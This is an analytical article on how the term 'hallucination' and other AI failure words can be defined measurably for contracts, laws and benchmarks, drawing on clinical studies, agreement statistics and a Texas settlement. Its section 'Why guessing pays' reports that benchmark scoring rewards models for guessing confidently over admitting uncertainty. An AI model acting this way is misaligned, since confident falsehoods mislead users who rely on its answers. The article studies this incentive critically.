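# Defining AI failures for contracts and regulation: hallucination, bias, malfunction and autonomous action

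## What a definition has to do in research, product, contract and law

Contracts, insurance policies and laws about artificial intelligence (AI) now use words such as hallucination, bias, malfunction and loss of control to describe how AI systems go wrong. Most of these words came from research papers or ordinary speech, where a loose meaning does little harm. In a legal text, a refund or a fine can depend on whether an event falls under the word, and researchers, vendors and legislators disagree on what the words cover. Hallucination, for example, broadly means output that is false or unsupported by its source, and a sentence can meet either condition without the other.

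In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys software that summarises patient notes using a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. The hospital's lawyers want some assurance about accuracy, so the vendor signs a contract promising a "hallucination rate below 1%". Six months later doctors complain of invented details in the summaries, and the hospital asks for its money back. Whether the vendor has broken the contract depends on what counts as a hallucination, what the 1% is a percentage of, who judges and which version of the model is covered, none of which the clause specifies.

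### How far the number can move

Studies of closely related tasks show how much the hallucination rate can depend on the definition. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 450 clinical notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written from transcripts of consultations. The doctors marked a sentence as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. They found 191 such sentences out of 12,999, or 1.47%, which would put the vendor in breach. But only 84 of the 191 were "major", meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If only those count, the rate is 0.65% and the vendor would not be in breach. A vendor could also argue that hallucinating means making things up. The doctors classed 82 sentences as fabrications, a rate of 0.63%, which would also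 keep the vendor out of breach. The other sentences wrongly negated a fact, guessed at a cause or mixed up unrelated topics.

Inferences are harder to classify. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* (Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena, Frutos-Reoyo et al., 2026) audited a few discharge reports phrase by phrase, with a separate category, "deductions", for content that the notes do not state but that a clinician could reasonably infer. In the eight reports written by GPT-5.2, 40 of 893 phrases were hallucinations (4.5%) and 201 were deductions. A hospital that counts anything not stated in the notes as a hallucination would put the rate at 27%.

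Definitions also differ on whether omissions count as hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues count them separately, but in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) one expert annotator marked a summary because it left out the patient's gastric bypass, while two others marked errors in the timeline of visits. *AI in conjunctivitis research* uses "hallucination rate" to mean the share of a chatbot's references that are fake or inaccurate, which would not help the hospital assess its summaries.

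A hallucination rate also depends on whether the denominator is sentences or whole notes. The notes in the GPT-4 study averaged about 29 sentences. If 1% of sentences were hallucinations and they occurred independently, about a quarter of all notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.99²⁹ ≈ 0.25). A doctor who says that one summary in four has something wrong with it and a vendor who says 1% may be describing the same product. Published figures come in both forms. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, cite the 1–2% range found in controlled note-writing alongside a figure of 42% from *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, and the 42% is the share of summaries with at least one hallucinated statement.

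Evaluators can also count units smaller than a sentence. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) split the same hospital narratives into 4,182 sentences and, separately, into 9,108 simple claims. A long sentence with one wrong detail counts as one error out of one when evaluators count sentences, but perhaps one out of three when they count claims.

Asgari and colleagues had two doctors judge each note, with a senior clinician to settle disagreements. That is careful work, but all the authors were employees of Tortus AI, which sells this kind of software, and a hospital in a dispute would hardly accept the vendor's staff as referee. The obvious alternative is to have clinicians audit their own AI-written notes, as in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, but that isn't independent either. The paper calls independent validation difficult because the underlying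 technology is proprietary and differs between products.

Naming the model version would help only partly, because hallucination rates also depend on the instructions and the steps around the model. Asgari and colleagues varied both while using a single version of GPT-4, and tested each configuration on 25 transcripts. One configuration produced 9 hallucinations. Adding a step that first extracted facts from the transcript raised the count to 54. Another configuration produced 3. At the study's average of about 720 sentences per experiment, the rates ranged from roughly 0.4% to 7.5% with the same model.

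### What readers need from each kind of text

Readers of research papers want to compare results across papers, but at present they mostly can't. In *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) cite hallucination rates for medical summaries from 1.47% to 61.6%, depending on the task and evaluation method. They rated 89% of the 216 publications they reviewed at high risk of bias, mainly because prompts, model versions or evaluation methods were poorly documented. Researchers can work with several definitions of hallucination, provided that each paper gives enough detail for readers to tell whether two rates measure the same thing.

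A vendor writing a brochure worries instead about whether it can back up the claim when a customer or regulator asks for evidence. A sales brochure for Tortus's software reprints the study by Asgari and colleagues and advertises "real-time safety assurance" to hospital information officers. The study can support a narrow claim about GPT-4 on the transcripts tested, many of them from mock consultations. The vendor would need further measurements to support a claim about next year's model on a busy ward.

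A definition in a contract has to let an outsider establish a breach. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts And Renegotiation*, point out that the parties may be unable to describe future events in enough detail for a court to verify later which ones occurred. Contract theory therefore distinguishes between what the parties can observe and what they can verify to a third party. Suppose the vendor updates its software and the summaries get worse. The doctors and the vendor's engineers both notice the decline, but without an agreed sample, unit of counting or judge, the hospital may be unable to prove it to a court.

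This problem gets worse over time. Hart uses the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract fixing the quantity, quality and price of the coal. Any such contract is incomplete because events will occur that the parties did not foresee, and the problem is greater for software, which changes much faster than coal. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* explains that when a contract cannot enforce the desired behaviour directly, the usual answer in this literature is to use incentives, including financial rewards and the allocation of control. The hospital could, for example, negotiate a right to cancel on short notice without having to prove that the system hallucinated.

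Lawyers who advise healthcare buyers mostly try to make the vendor's promise checkable. Epstein Becker Green, in its *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist*, recommends specific performance metrics and explicitly defined testing in place of broad accuracy guarantees. Foley & Lardner, in *5 Key Contracting Considerations for Digital Health Companies Working with AI Vendors*, adds acceptance tests by users and remedies such as service credits or termination. Morgan Lewis, in *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026), suggests putting performance guarantees into service level agreements, the part of a contract that sets measurable targets. This advice is sound but limited, because "below 1%" already looks like a specific metric, and a hospital could nominally follow the advice and still end up with the clause it has.

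Laws bind people who never negotiated them, so those people need fair notice, meaning that they can work out beforehand whether a law covers their conduct. Legislators must also expect some companies to rearrange their products to escape the law. These two demands conflict, and choosing between rules and standards is largely a matter of balancing them. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while a court usually decides the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. In Kaplow's analysis, a rule generally takes more work to write, because someone has to work out the answer in advance. A standard takes more work to apply, because everyone who must obey it has to predict the answer and a court has to decide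 it in each case. Rules therefore tend to be more efficient where the same question comes up often.

A law that capped hallucinations at 1% of sentences would give vendors a clear limit, but they could meet it by padding each summary with safe, empty sentences. A law against summaries that "materially mislead" clinicians would be harder to dodge, but a vendor might learn what it meant only by losing a case. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, stresses that a law's precision is separate from when its meaning is settled. Lawmakers can write a crude rule or a finely graded one, and courts can likewise work out a standard in more or less detail. The hospital's clause contains a number, as a rule might, but neither side defined the word in front of it, so a judge would have to supply that word's meaning after the event. In Kaplow's terms, much of the clause is therefore a standard,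 which the hospital probably did not realise when it agreed to the clause.

### Definitions that state a procedure

One remedy is an operational definition, which states a procedure anyone can use to decide whether a case counts. Asgari and colleagues come close to one with a method that others could repeat: two doctors compare every sentence with the transcript, mark what the transcript does not support, and pass disagreements to a senior clinician.

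A repeatable procedure can still have low validity, meaning that it measures something other than what it is named after. Checking each statement against the patient's earlier notes, the natural procedure for the hospital, has this problem. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) applied such a check to summaries written by physicians. It split the summaries for 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 facts and used a language model to look for support in the earlier notes. The model found support for 18.8% of the facts, so counting every unsupported fact as a hallucination would label about four fifths of what the physicians wrote as hallucinated.

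Dua and colleagues say that missing support does not make a statement wrong, since a physician may have drawn on a conversation with the patient or on a decision made that day. Part of the gap probably comes from the database, MIMIC-III, which lacks inpatient notes from outside the intensive care unit, as Chung and colleagues note. Under a test of this kind, a hospital's patchy record-keeping raises the vendor's measured hallucination rate.

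Two people following the procedure should also reach the same answer. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent judges give the same case the same label, and Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct it for chance. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, two clinicians independently flagged hallucinations in the same 228 sentences from AI-written summaries of hospital stays. The study includes the counts needed to calculate kappa.

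| | Clinician 2 flagged | Clinician 2 did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 flagged | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinician 1 did not flag | 2 | 214 | 216 |
| Total | 6 | 222 | 228 |

The clinicians agreed on 4 + 214 = 218 sentences, or 95.6%, which sounds excellent. But both of them left nearly everything unflagged, so they would have agreed on most sentences even if each had scattered flags at random. The chance that both flag a given sentence is 12/228 × 6/228, about 0.001. The chance that neither does is 216/228 × 222/228, about 0.922. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.924 before rounding. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

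κ = (0.956 − 0.924) / (1 − 0.924) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as one common minimum for strong agreement and 0.80 as the minimum in many texts. The kappa for these two clinicians is below both.

Kappa can be misleading when the thing being counted is rare. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of raters gave identical scores 97% of the time on one measure but had a kappa of −0.01, because almost every conversation got the top score and a few differences were enough to bring kappa down. It is safer to look at the disputed cases as well. The two clinicians agreed on only 4 of the 14 sentences that at least one of them flagged. Chung and colleagues, with three clinicians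 per statement, found 88.5% agreement on claims from AI-written text but only 34% on those that at least one clinician had marked "not supported". Some of that drop is automatic, since the selection leaves out every claim that all three accepted, but the lower figure still matters because a hallucination clause counts the flagged statements.

Clinician 1's flags give a rate of 5.3% and clinician 2's give 2.6%. Both are well over the hospital's limit, so the disagreement would not affect the outcome here. For a product with a quarter as many errors, the same two clinicians might find rates of 1.3% and 0.7%, and the vendor's liability would depend on which clinician the parties had hired.

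### Measurable and stable

All this suggests that the definition of any term for an AI failure should be measurable and stable. A definition is measurable if an outsider such as a court, an auditor or an insurer can apply it with repeatable results. It is stable if it continues to cover the same kind of event as systems, uses and tests change. The hospital's clause is not measurable as written. Specifying the unit, the judges and the software configuration could make it measurable, but it might still be unstable, because a score can lose its meaning once vendors tune their products to the test.

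The blood-alcohol limit for drivers passes both tests. Most US states make it an offence to drive with 0.08 grams or more of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Different laboratories can measure the same sample without judging how drunk the driver seemed. The limit also applies unchanged to newly invented drinks, which contain the same alcohol molecule as beer, and to drivers of electric cars. It is only moderately valid as a measure of dangerous driving, since some people drive badly below the limit and a few heavy drinkers drive adequately above it. Legislators accept this mismatch and generally keep a separate offence of driving while impaired, which is a standard, for cases the limit doesn't cover, such as a driver on sedatives.

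## What researchers count as a hallucination

Hallucination has no agreed, measurable test. Researchers broadly agree that the word covers fluent text with something wrong in it, but some check the text against a document the user supplied, some against facts about the world, and some against a mixture of the two.

### Unfaithful, unsupported or false

*AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces the term to computer vision in about 2000, where it was a positive word for adding plausible pixels to sharpen a blurry image. It came to mean a fault when researchers applied it to systems that write text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines it as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and many later papers start from this definition.

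Ji and colleagues distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 but its summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. The same article doesn't mention Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, so a summary that reports them contains an extrinsic hallucination whether or not the trials took place. Ji and colleagues accept that such additions can be true and even helpful, but say most researchers treat them with caution because nobody can check them against the source.

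This definition works for summaries and translations. It works less well when someone asks a chatbot a question without supplying a document. As chatbots spread, people increasingly used the word for false statements in general. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, a "plausible but false or misleading response". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses the word for overconfident, plausible falsehoods.

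In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) state the old and new senses as parallel criteria. Under "reference faithfulness", an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under "factual correctness", it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or a specific factual claim that is false. The criteria give different results when an answer is right but says more than the reference does. For example, if the question asks for the capital of Australia and the reference answer is "Canberra", the reply "Canberra, where parliament has met since 1927" is a hallucination under reference faithfulness but not under factual correctness.

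The definition given to an evaluator can greatly change how many hallucinations it finds. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small models, and a human annotator labelled each for factual correctness. They then had seven LLMs label the same answers under different instructions. Given an instruction resembling the faithfulness criterion, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers from one of the small models, where the human had flagged 153. Told to flag only contradictions and false claims, it flagged 176. Across the three sets of answers, its agreement with the human, measured by kappa, was 0.02 to 0.31 under the first instruction and 0.62 to 0.78 under the second. Deleting the extra details from answers cut the share of correct answers wrongly flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%, which supports the explanation that true elaborations caused many of the wrong flags.

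Claude Opus 4.7's labels hardly changed between the two instructions and were already close to the human's under the first. So two leading models can apply different definitions of hallucination when given the same instruction. A contract that uses an automatic judge to count hallucinations would therefore need to specify both the judge and the wording of its instructions. Faithfulness is probably the right criterion for the hospital's summaries, and Valjakka and colleagues say the same of summarisation generally. They object to benchmarks that are meant to measure truth but measure support instead.

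### Audits of usage

Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. From 3,753 records, they extracted 333 that defined AI hallucination or borrowed a definition. They found no standard definition, and definitions sometimes contradicted each other within a single field. In machine translation alone, papers described hallucinated output as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" and "abnormal and unrelated". A translation that drops half a sentence is inadequate but still related to the original. The search was broad but incomplete. Google Scholar returned 17,000 records, too many to read, so the researchers cut them to 89 by requiring exact phrases. The search also ended less than a year after ChatGPT launched, and the researchers saw hardly any definitions outside computer science from before the launch.

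Venkit and colleagues (2024) audited 103 publications in natural language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), Venkit's team too found shifting definitions of hallucination, and a gap between how researchers define the term and how affected users experience the problem.

Müller and colleagues' own questionnaire gives some idea of what that gap might contain. They had 193 people try to provoke hallucinations and then rate the output on scales from −1 to +1. On average, participants rated factual accuracy at 0.34, the traceability of sources at 0.18 and the honesty of the presentation at 0.09. These ratings are impressions, since nobody checked whether the answers were true. Still, they suggest that when a doctor complains of hallucinations, part of the complaint may be about confident wording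 or missing sources, which a count of false sentences would not include.

Papers that use human judges are often no clearer. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviews 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. Most compared the output with the input text. Only seven papers compared it with outside knowledge, and in eleven the reviewers couldn't tell what the judges had compared it with. Five gave no definition, and judges in one had instructions to award a 0 for "no stuff that is not factual". Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that every definition specify what the output is compared with, whether an unverifiable claim is enough or only a contradiction counts, and how finely to divide the errors. A contract could reasonably start with the same three points.

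### How often annotators agree

Of those 64 evaluations, 27 did not report how well annotators agreed. Schmidtová and colleagues classed agreement as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in 2. They suspect that some researchers left out poor figures, so the published ones probably overstate agreement.

Agreement between annotators also varies a good deal. Researchers measure it with Cohen's kappa or, for larger panels, Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which use much the same scale. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators reached kappas between 0.94 and 0.98. They had verified answers, supporting evidence, and a rule that a wrong answer given with hesitation is an error but not a hallucination. The two annotators in Valjakka and colleagues' study, who could look things up when the reference answer was too short to settle a claim, reached 0.81. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination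 Detection* (2026) reports only 0.46 for answers based on retrieved documents. Its researchers had chosen the answers that overlapped least with a human-written one, which made the cases harder.

Borderline cases cause much of the disagreement among annotators. Annotators in *FaithBench* (2024) sorted summaries by whether they contained unwanted, questionable or benign hallucinations, or none. Agreement was 0.75 on the clearly consistent and clearly unwanted summaries. It fell to 0.58 when the questionable and benign ones were included, and was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round, before annotators revisited their labels. Annotators also agree less when asked for more detail. In *HIVE* (2026), agreement was 0.88 on whether an answer was correct and 0.80 on which type of hallucination it contained.

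Expertise improves agreement somewhat. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022) reports agreement of 0.89 among expert annotators on one set of conversations and 0.75 among crowd workers labelling a larger sample. But experts don't always agree, as the two clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study showed. Annotators agree most when the task resembles marking a test against an answer key. Lawsuits are more likely to depend on the kind of questionable summaries that the FaithBench annotators struggled to agree on.

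### A single definition with adjustable parts

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tries to cover all this with one definition: hallucination is inaccurate world modelling that a user can observe in the output. This means the text implies a picture of the world that is wrong somewhere. An evaluator has to specify several components before applying the definition. The right-hand column below shows them for the hospital's software.

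| Component | What it settles | For the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Reference world model | What counts as true | The patient's notes |
| View function | Which part of that world the model can see | Notes from this admission only |
| Conflict policy | Which source wins when two disagree | The latest entry |
| Claim extraction | How to split the output into checkable claims | Each symptom, dose and date separately |
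| Truth function | Whether each claim is true, false or unknown | A reviewer's comparison with the notes |

Under Liu and colleagues' definition, an output counts as a hallucination if and only if at least one of its claims is false. The view function creates no exceptions to this rule. In one of their examples, a model given no documents names the wrong winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and its answer still counts as a hallucination.

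Liu and colleagues illustrate the definition with their opening puzzle, in which a user gives a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the passage overrides real-world facts, because it contradicts the passage, but it is correct if real-world facts override the passage. The definition therefore gives a clear answer only after someone has chosen the conflict policy. Liu and colleagues concede this, and say that evaluators already make such choices without stating them.

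The definition also fits the older ones less closely than the word "unified" implies, because it does not count claims labeled unknown as hallucinations. If the hospital's software adds a headache that the notes neither mention nor rule out, the claim would naturally be labeled unknown, so it would not be a hallucination. Ji and colleagues would call it an extrinsic hallucination, and the doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study would have marked it. An evaluator can get the older result by treating the notes as complete, so that anything missing from them counts as false. Liu and colleagues do this in an example about a company's earnings report. But hospital notes aren't complete, and under the same rule most of what physicians themselves write would count as hallucinated, as Dua and colleagues found.

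The proposal is most convincing where a computer can represent the entire reference world. In chess, for example, a program can check the claim that White can capture the queen in one move, so there is no need for annotators and no room for dispute. For contracts, the proposal is more useful as a list of things the parties should specify.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the main definitions to four kinds of output that are hard to classify. Its first two columns show the two parts of Ji and colleagues' definition separately, since some evaluators use only one.

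| Output | Contradicts the source | Unsupported by the source | False about the world | Inaccurate world modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement, false citation | Only if the cited work disagrees | Yes, if the cited work is the source | Only if the citation counts as a claim | Only if the citation counts as a claim |
| Outdated fact | Only if the source is newer | Only if the source is newer | Yes | Depends on the version of the reference |
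| Requested fiction | Usually no | Yes, read literally | Yes, read literally | No, if the request sets the reference world |
| Harmful omission | No | No | No | No |

Whether a statement counts as a hallucination can depend on how the evaluator splits it into claims, which most definitions leave open. Suppose an assistant correctly states that a drug can damage the kidneys, but cites a real trial that never examined kidneys. A Stanford study of legal research tools calls such statements misgrounded. An evaluator will find a falsehood only if they check the claim "this trial found kidney damage" as well as the medical claim.

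Outdated facts were common enough in one medical study to need their own category. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 claims that an automatic checker had flagged as conflicting with cardiology guidelines. Only 284 contradicted the guidelines. The checker was wrong about 235, and another 50 were correct according to an outside source. The remaining 37 were mismatches between guideline versions. If a contract counted every flag as a hallucination, the vendor would be answerable for more than twice as many as the audit confirmed. A model that repeats last year's recommended dose may be reproducing its source accurately, so a contract should name the edition of the guidelines and the date from which that edition applies.

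Researchers have applied the label "hallucination" even to fiction that a model was asked to write. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, under the pretext of a game, to write "minor" and "major" hallucinations. One of the major ones changed the colour white to neon green. The 419 participants rated the genuine answers as most accurate and the major fabrications as least accurate. These ratings are evidence of how well readers spot falsehoods, but not of how often the model errs, because it was following instructions. Liu and colleagues' definition handles requested fiction best, since the evaluator can treat the story as the reference world and count only departures from it.

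None of the four definitions in the table covers omissions, because they all apply only to claims that the output makes. A discharge summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy could kill the patient even though the notes support every sentence in it. Some researchers do count omissions as hallucinations. Schmidtová and colleagues, for example, quote a clinical evaluation whose definition of hallucination includes missing information. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) instead calls omissions coverage errors, and a separate term seems better. Annotators had a list of the arguments that each answer was supposed to convey, and they agreed more about coverage errors (0.73) than about hallucinations (0.60). The hospital could also treat omissions separately, in a clause listing what every summary must contain, such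 as allergies and current medicines.

### Confabulation, bullshit and the causes they imply

Some critics want to drop the word "hallucination". According to Maleki and colleagues, Østergaard and colleagues argue that an AI system has no senses and so cannot misperceive anything, and that the metaphor adds to the stigma of schizophrenia.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the term "confabulation" in its 2024 risk profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1. NIST uses it for false content that a system presents confidently, and for output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier statements. In medicine, confabulating means filling a gap in memory with something false, without intending to deceive. That is closer than "hallucination" to what happens when a model invents a reference, though Maleki and colleagues point out that "confabulation"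 also comes from mental health.

Hicks and colleagues (2024) argue for the term "bullshit", meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Müller and colleagues summarise their view as holding that the model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything.

Each word implies a different fix. If the problem is faulty perception, better source documents should help. If models fill gaps, developers should train them to recognise the gaps, and if models are indifferent to truth, developers have to change what training rewards. Müller and colleagues cite evidence that complicates the charge of indifference. On multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, the probabilities that larger models assign to their answers match their actual success rates reasonably well. The models therefore contain some information about what is likely to be true, even if their answers don't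 convey it. A contract can avoid this argument by defining hallucination by the output. If the hospital had to prove why the software invented a symptom, it would need access to the model and an expert willing to interpret it.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues offer a statistical account of the cause in two parts. The first concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. They imagine a test in which someone has to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that the model's rate of generating errors has a floor:

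error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid statements ÷ erroneous statements) − δ

The last two terms are often small. The ratio in the middle is tiny for birthdays because each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is low after pretraining. The floor therefore depends mostly on how badly the model sorts valid statements from errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

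This doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished product, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would make none. The second part of the account tries to explain why developers' later training doesn't teach models to say so more often. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than abstaining. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA and SWE-bench.

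Penalizing wrong answers discourages guessing when a model is unsure. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing models for declining to answer, because they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can outweigh the benchmarks that do. The lower bound on errors is a mathematical result, but the claim about scoring is an argument from incentives, which is plausible but harder to test because developers train models in many ways at once.

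The account also exposes a problem in Liu and colleagues' proposal. They want to exclude "incentive errors", in which a model may register its uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. Yet their formal definition counts every false claim as a hallucination, whatever its cause. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. All three are hallucinations under the formal definition, but the proposal might exclude them as incentive errors, and an outsider who sees only the dates can't tell whether it should.

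### A hallucination rate that counts abstentions

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a widely quoted measure that does give credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge across more than 40 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined, and it can rank models in the opposite order from a simple count of wrong answers. Take two hypothetical models that each face 100 questions:

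| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong | 6 | 10 |
| Abstained | 4 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |
| Wrong answers per question | 6% | 10% |
| Wrong answers per answer given | 6 ÷ 96 ≈ 6% | 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 17% |

Model A's hallucination rate is three times model B's, but a user who asks both the same questions will get fewer false answers from model A. Model B is better at declining when it doesn't have the answer. Someone choosing a model for a product with a separate fact database might care about that ability, but most buyers who see a "hallucination rate" will assume it means wrong answers per question.

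Among real models, too, the one with the higher hallucination rate can give fewer wrong answers, as Gemini 3 Pro Preview did compared with GPT-5. The rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model did not answer correctly. The benchmark paper *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5, so it answered wrongly on 0.61 × 0.81, or about 49%, of all questions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88% for Gemini, or wrong answers on about 40% of all questions.

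By September 2026 the rates still covered nearly the whole range. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. The most accurate model Artificial Analysis listed that month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra therefore did not answer at least a third of them correctly, and its 51% rate means it gave false answers to at least a sixth of all the questions. The questions are deliberately hard, so the proportion would presumably be lower in ordinary use. In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so later scores are not directly comparable.

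MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, 1%, which means it declined almost every question it did not answer correctly. A vendor can lower the rate by making a model less useful. If model A refused 40 of the questions it now answers correctly, it would still give 6 wrong answers, but the denominator would grow from 10 to 50 and the rate would fall from 60% to 12%.

Artificial Analysis guards against this by publishing accuracy alongside the rate. Its overall ranking gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. But people often quote the figures without their definitions. The newsletter article that gave Gemini's scores describes the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. That definition must be wrong, because a model that answers 54% of questions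 correctly can't answer 88% incorrectly. An earlier article in the same newsletter, *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, described the denominator correctly.

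## Hallucination in marketing claims, contracts and court cases

Vendors also advertise hallucination rates, and in 2024 a US state challenged one. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment, much like the product in the hospital example. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In a press release announcing a settlement, the Texas Attorney General's Office (2024) alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time. The office did not need a law about AI because it relied on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer-protection law.

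Pieces denied wrongdoing. In a statement in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. It had used its own system for classifying errors by severity, and it pointed out that the industry had no common system for this kind of summary. It also objected that the press release raised patient safety, which the agreement does not mention. The press release gives no corrected rate, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the advertised figure was wrong, or by how much.

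Pieces paid no penalty. For five years, it must disclose what any metric in its advertising means and how it calculated it, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). It can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers its products' known or reasonably knowable risks and give them enough documentation to "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

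The agreement describes hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading", which is broad enough to include a summary that gives a wrong impression even though every sentence is true. As the law firms describe the terms, Pieces can still choose its own meaning of "severe", but it must disclose that meaning, so a hospital that reads the disclosure can decide whether the definition suits it. The auditor option is weaker because a company that takes it can apparently advertise the number without the definition.

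### Checking a rate of 1 in 100,000

Even with a clear definition, someone would have to check a huge number of summaries to verify a rate this low. Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If the true rate is *p* and errors occur independently, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be 5% or less:

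(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99999) ≈ 299,600

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: if *n* checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. By this rule, 300 error-free sentences would be enough to support the hospital's 1% limit, but supporting Pieces's claim would take about 300,000 error-free summaries. Reading those at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. If the reviewers found one severe hallucination, they would need about 474,000 summaries to support the same claim, and if they found two, about 630,000.

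Pieces had enough summaries to sample from, having recently announced a total of more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the advertised rate was right and applied to whole summaries, at most about 54 of them contained a severe hallucination. But "1 per 100,000" does not specify a unit. If the unit was a sentence and the summaries were as long as the notes in Asgari and colleagues' study, the same rate would allow about 1,600 severe hallucinations.

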